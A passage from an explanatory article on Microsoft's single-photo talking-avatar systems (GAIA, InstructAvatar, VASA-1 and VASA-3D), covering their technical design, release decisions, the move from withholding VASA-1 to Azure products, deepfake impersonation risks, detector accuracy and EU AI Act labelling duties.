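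The researchers started from "pretrained emotion-unaware models", which they don't name. To avoid disrupting what those models had learned, they passed the text through a convolution whose weights all start at zero, so the text has no effect at first and gains influence as the weights change during training. Removing this step worsened Sync-D from 9.653 to 12.832.

The pretrained models may well have been GAIA's. Wang and colleagues give the size of the latents for a "base" version of GAIA, and their VAE, like GAIA's, has about 700 million parameters. They also list only 68 hours of filtered training video, which is very little for training networks this large from scratch. But they never say that they loaded GAIA's weights.

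Their tests also provide a second set of human ratings for GAIA. Fifteen "experienced users" rated each system from 1 to 5. These are the averages for portraits from outside the training data:

| System | Naturalness | Lip sync | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 3.46 | 3.62 | 2.36 |
| GAIA | 4.47 | 4.51 | 1.83 |
| InstructAvatar | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.52 |

The gap in emotion is unsurprising, since only InstructAvatar received instructions about it. It is more surprising that GAIA scored below MakeItTalk on emotion, since MakeItTalk had no such instructions either. New raters again scored GAIA above MakeItTalk in naturalness and lip synchronization, but the teams overlapped, so this was not an independent test.

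The experiment also confirmed that GAIA's reference frame can reveal the emotion. When Wang and colleagues stopped taking that frame from a video with a different emotion, their score for matching the intended facial movements fell from 0.552 to 0.339, while lip synchronization barely changed.

Neither version of the paper links to code or weights. The version Wang and colleagues published at AAAI links to a demonstration page and the longer preprint, but neither provides the trained model needed to run the system.

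### From VASA-1 to VASA-3D

VASA-1 has a documented successor, *VASA-3D*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, which turns a single portrait into a 3D head that a viewer can see from different angles. Five of VASA-3D's seven authors had worked on VASA-1, and a sixth, Yu Deng, appears in the VASA-1 acknowledgments.

The new system reuses VASA-1 at several points. VASA-1 first animates the portrait with movements from up to 10 hours of other people's videos, producing many images of the same face in different poses, each paired with its motion latent. The researchers then fit a 3D head to these images. The head consists of many small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussians, each with its own position, rotation, size, color and opacity. VASA-1's diffusion model then converts speech into motion latents, which move the blobs.

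The VASA-1 team had acknowledged that, without an explicit 3D face model, skin texture can appear to stick in place as the head moves. VASA-3D addresses this by attaching its Gaussians to FLAME, a parametric head model similar to a 3DMM. FLAME's range of expressions comes from scans of only a few hundred people, so using it alone would bring back the limits that GAIA's developers criticized in such models. VASA-3D uses FLAME only for the basic movement, and a second network adjusts each Gaussian according to the VASA-1 motion latent to add detail that FLAME can't express.

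VASA-3D generates 512 × 512 video at up to 75 frames per second, but it has to train a new 3D head for each portrait, whereas GAIA and VASA-1 can animate a new portrait immediately. In their experiments, the researchers used four Nvidia A100 processors for the training.

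## What was released, and the deepfake concerns

The GAIA papers are public, and He and colleagues posted sample videos on a project page. The page lists no download for the system and no website where people can try it with their own portraits.

### GAIA's release record

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Paper | Public, as the 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference version |
| Demonstration videos | On the project page, for speech, driving video, head pose, full control and text |
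| Code | The project page refers to "the codes" but names no repository |
| Weights | None offered on the project page |
| Internal training videos | None offered on the project page |
| Public demo | None offered on the project page |

In a short statement on responsible use, He and colleagues "discourage users from using the codes" to make deceptive content, which reads as if they expected people to have the code. They may have planned a release that never happened, or they may have used standard wording.

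The GAIA paper gives no reason for the missing code and weights, and it doesn't announce a decision to hold GAIA back. Safety may have played a part, but so may commercial interests or restrictions on the internal videos. Microsoft did not offer GAIA to the public, but there is no evidence that it refused to do so because of deepfakes, synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

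The same statement presents GAIA as a research tool and suggests two ways to address misuse. One is watermarking, which marks a video so that people or software can identify it as synthetic. The statement calls this a common approach but doesn't say that GAIA uses it. The other is using GAIA's videos to train "discriminative models", presumably including detectors that tell real videos from fake ones.

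### Why one photo matters

A user needs only one photo of someone to make a talking avatar of them with GAIA. The person doesn't have to supply video, sit for a recording or even know about it. Many people have a suitable portrait on a company website or social media profile.

GAIA does not imitate voices, so a convincing impersonation also needs a real recording of the person, a good mimic or a voice-cloning program. TechSpot, a technology news site, raised the possibility of adding voice cloning when it covered VASA-1.

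Avatar systems that need more material than GAIA unintentionally give people some protection from impersonation. Microsoft asks for at least 10 minutes of video to build a custom video avatar with its commercial service, according to the documentation page *what is custom text to speech avatar*. An impersonator could still collect that much footage of a celebrity, but would struggle to find 10 suitable minutes of most private individuals. A system that works from one portrait removes this obstacle, so consent depends entirely on rules and their enforcement.

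Unlike VASA-1, GAIA can't respond during a live call, but fraudsters don't always need live video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters. Hong Kong officials later said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from publicly available footage, and that the people on screen did not really interact with the employee.

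The Arup case shows how much damage a prepared deepfake can do, but it is not evidence of harm from GAIA or VASA-1, since neither has any known connection to it and the fraud took place before Microsoft announced VASA-1. The criminals had existing footage, so they did not need to animate a single photo. Systems like GAIA would make the same kind of fraud possible by impersonating people who have never appeared in a public video.

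### Azure's avatars: access with conditions

Microsoft was already offering customers talking avatars when the GAIA preprint appeared. *Azure AI Speech announces public preview of text to speech avatar* (Ma, 2023), published eleven days earlier on 15 November, introduced a service that turns written text into video of a photorealistic speaking person. Customers could also use it to build interactive bots. A headline on the news site TechCrunch called this Azure service, not GAIA, a "deepfakes creator".

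The service offers ready-made and custom avatars. Custom avatars carry the greater risk of impersonation, and Microsoft restricts them. According to Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar*, customers must apply for access, which Microsoft grants based on who they are and how they plan to use the avatar. They must also upload a video of the person the avatar depicts reading a statement that acknowledges the use of their image and voice.

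According to a reply on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft reviews each application and enables the feature manually, usually within one or two weeks but sometimes later. For an avatar made from a photo, it also asks for consent material and sets the avatar up by hand.

These checks are much stronger than GAIA's request that users behave responsibly. Microsoft can turn down an applicant, and a recorded statement is harder to fake than a ticked box. But Microsoft requires consent for a photo only if it shows a real person, so a dishonest customer could claim that a stranger's portrait was computer-generated, and a reviewer might have trouble proving otherwise.

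### VASA-1: from refusal to product

Unlike GAIA's developers, the VASA-1 team explicitly refused to release their system. On the *VASA-1* project page, they call it "only a research demonstration" and say they have no plans to release a product, an API through which other software could use it, an online demo, further implementation details or "any related offerings". They say this will hold "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with "proper regulations".

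Microsoft doesn't explain how it would become certain, or which regulations it had in mind. The Stack, a technology news site, compared the decision with Meta's earlier choice to keep a speech generator private until synthetic speech became easier to detect. Researchers can at least partly test Meta's condition by measuring how often detectors catch synthetic speech, while Microsoft would judge for itself whether its own condition had been met.

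The press treated VASA-1 as a deepfake tool from the start. The trade publication Biometric Update's article *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* described it as so good at imitating humans that it threatened real people. This coverage was about VASA-1, though people sometimes apply it to Microsoft's avatar research in general.

Microsoft later dropped its refusal. The first product to use the technology was apparently Copilot Portraits, a set of animated faces for voice conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* (29 September 2025) does not name the underlying model, but Gülen's *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI* (2025) identifies it as VASA-1.

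Copilot Portraits avoids most of the impersonation risk. Users choose from 40 faces that Microsoft selected and made non-photorealistic, so they can't animate a photo of someone they know. The company also limited the experiment to adults, capped the time they could spend on it and made clear that they were talking to an AI. It opened the feature to a small group in Canada, the UK and the US.

Two months later, at its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of Photo Avatar, which creates an expressive avatar from a single image supplied by the customer and is "powered by Microsoft Research's VASA-1 model". The research team had ruled out a product 19 months earlier. Microsoft's *Azure-Speech-Text-to-speech-Avatar*, the catalogue entry for the wider avatar service, also mentions VASA-1 but not GAIA, and lists the service as generally available.

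Microsoft then made custom photo avatars easier to create. According to its June announcement, *Generally Available* (2026), creating one had previously required a slow manual process that only a small number of partners could use. Customers can now create an avatar themselves through a guided process, in hours instead of weeks. The announcement doesn't mention consent or eligibility, but it links to the setup instructions, where Microsoft has required both recorded consent and approved access.

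The change makes the remaining checks more important. A slow manual process delays honest customers, but it also gives staff a chance to notice suspicious requests. If customers can make avatars in hours, protection against misuse depends on how carefully Microsoft approves customers beforehand and whether it can detect false claims of consent.

Microsoft eventually let customers use VASA-1's technology through a service, on its own terms. This is less restrictive than its original refusal to release the technology, but far more restrictive than publishing the weights. Once people have the weights on their own computers, the developer can't withdraw access or check whose face they are animating.

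### Does withholding a system help?

The main argument for withholding GAIA's weights is that it makes impersonation harder. Without them, an impersonator would have to gather a large collection of suitable video and rebuild the system from the paper, and most fraudsters lack both the skills and the patience to do that.

For a well-equipped research group, however, computing power is a modest barrier. The *VASA-1* team trained their face model in about seven days and their diffusion model in about three, on a workstation with four Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards. Their smaller-data version also showed that good lip synchronization doesn't require a huge dataset. Data preparation and unpublished details probably matter more, which may be why the team refused to release "additional implementation details" as well as the system itself.

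The protection gained by withholding GAIA also depends on what other tools are available. SadTalker was already public when GAIA appeared, and both Microsoft teams ran it in their tests. Since people could already make a photo talk, keeping GAIA private could only deny them better quality.

That difference was large in late 2023, since raters found GAIA's videos much more natural than SadTalker's. Withholding GAIA may have had some value then, because a more natural video should fool more people, although one that looks slightly wrong may still fool someone on a small screen.

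Any such advantage has since shrunk. On 28 May 2025, 18 months after the GAIA preprint, the Chinese technology company Tencent released the weights and code to run *HunyuanVideo-Avatar* (2025), an audio-driven system that can animate several characters and control their emotions. Neosapience's *TalkingAvatar (TA2.0)*, which also has downloadable weights, takes a reference image, a speech recording and an optional text prompt. No published test compares either system with GAIA, but anyone with suitable hardware can now do the basic task GAIA demonstrated.

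Delaying a release can still be useful if someone uses the time to build safeguards. TechSpot doubted that this was happening with VASA-1, and argued that withholding the system was the team's only tangible step against abuse. The VASA-1 researchers had pointed out that their videos still contained identifiable artifacts, but TechSpot objected that viewers could not rely on those flaws for long because the team was working to improve the system.

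The criticism is fair about the artifacts but too harsh about the team's other work. *VASA-1* also reports that the team trained a detector and used its own videos to improve more general detectors. The main problem is that outsiders can't check how well this worked.

Withholding GAIA also makes claims about its quality harder to check. Other researchers can't run it on new portraits, look for cases where it fails or test whether it works equally well for people of different ages and skin tones. They have to rely on the developers' scores and videos the developers chose.

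### Using synthetic videos to catch deepfakes

He and colleagues sensibly suggest that GAIA's output could help train deepfake detectors. A detector that has learned only the flaws of older generators may miss fakes from a new one. But as long as GAIA stays private, only its developers and people they share it with can generate the training examples, and He and colleagues don't report having trained a detector.

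Microsoft could have helped deepfake detection research without releasing the model, for instance by publishing a large set of watermarked videos of consenting or fictional people. Researchers could have trained detectors on these videos, while impersonators could not have used GAIA to animate a new face. Outsiders could also have tested how easy GAIA's videos are to recognize.

The VASA-1 team trained a detector on their own system's videos, and *VASA-1* reports its accuracy as 97.8%. The paper does not describe the test videos or report separately how often the detector missed fakes and how often it flagged real videos. Those rates matter a great deal in practice because most videos are real.

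Suppose a website checks 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and the detector is right 97.8% of the time on both kinds. The detector would catch about 98 of the fakes, but it would also flag 2.2% of the 99,900 real videos, or about 2,200. Only about 4% of the flagged videos would be fake, so the website could not just delete everything the detector flagged.

A detector that catches fakes from one generator may also miss fakes from others. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which reflects how reliably a detector ranks fakes as more suspicious than real items. For open-source video detectors, the AUC was 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

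These results cover many kinds of deepfake, so they don't show how well the detectors would do on talking avatars alone. They do support training detectors on output from new generators. The VASA-1 researchers report that adding their videos to the training data led to an "obvious improvement" in detecting other forgeries, but they call the work preliminary and give no figures.

Ordinary viewers cannot be relied on to spot deepfakes either. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56% across all media and 57% for video. Neither average was statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the videos in those studies came from older generators, so people may do worse against current ones.

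### Labelling under EU law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires those who make a deepfake with an AI system to disclose that the content is artificial. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this duty takes effect.

Under a second duty, companies that provide the generators must mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. This would make the watermarks He and colleagues suggested a legal requirement for a comparable system on the EU market. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty, but it did not propose postponing the duty to disclose deepfakes.

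The rules work better for a service such as Azure's than for downloadable weights. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can mark every video before the customer receives it. Someone who runs a model at home may be able to remove the marking step, and the duty to disclose does not cover purely personal, non-professional use. Fraudsters are unlikely to label their videos even when the law requires it, so their targets will still need other ways to check a request, such as calling the supposed sender back on a known number.
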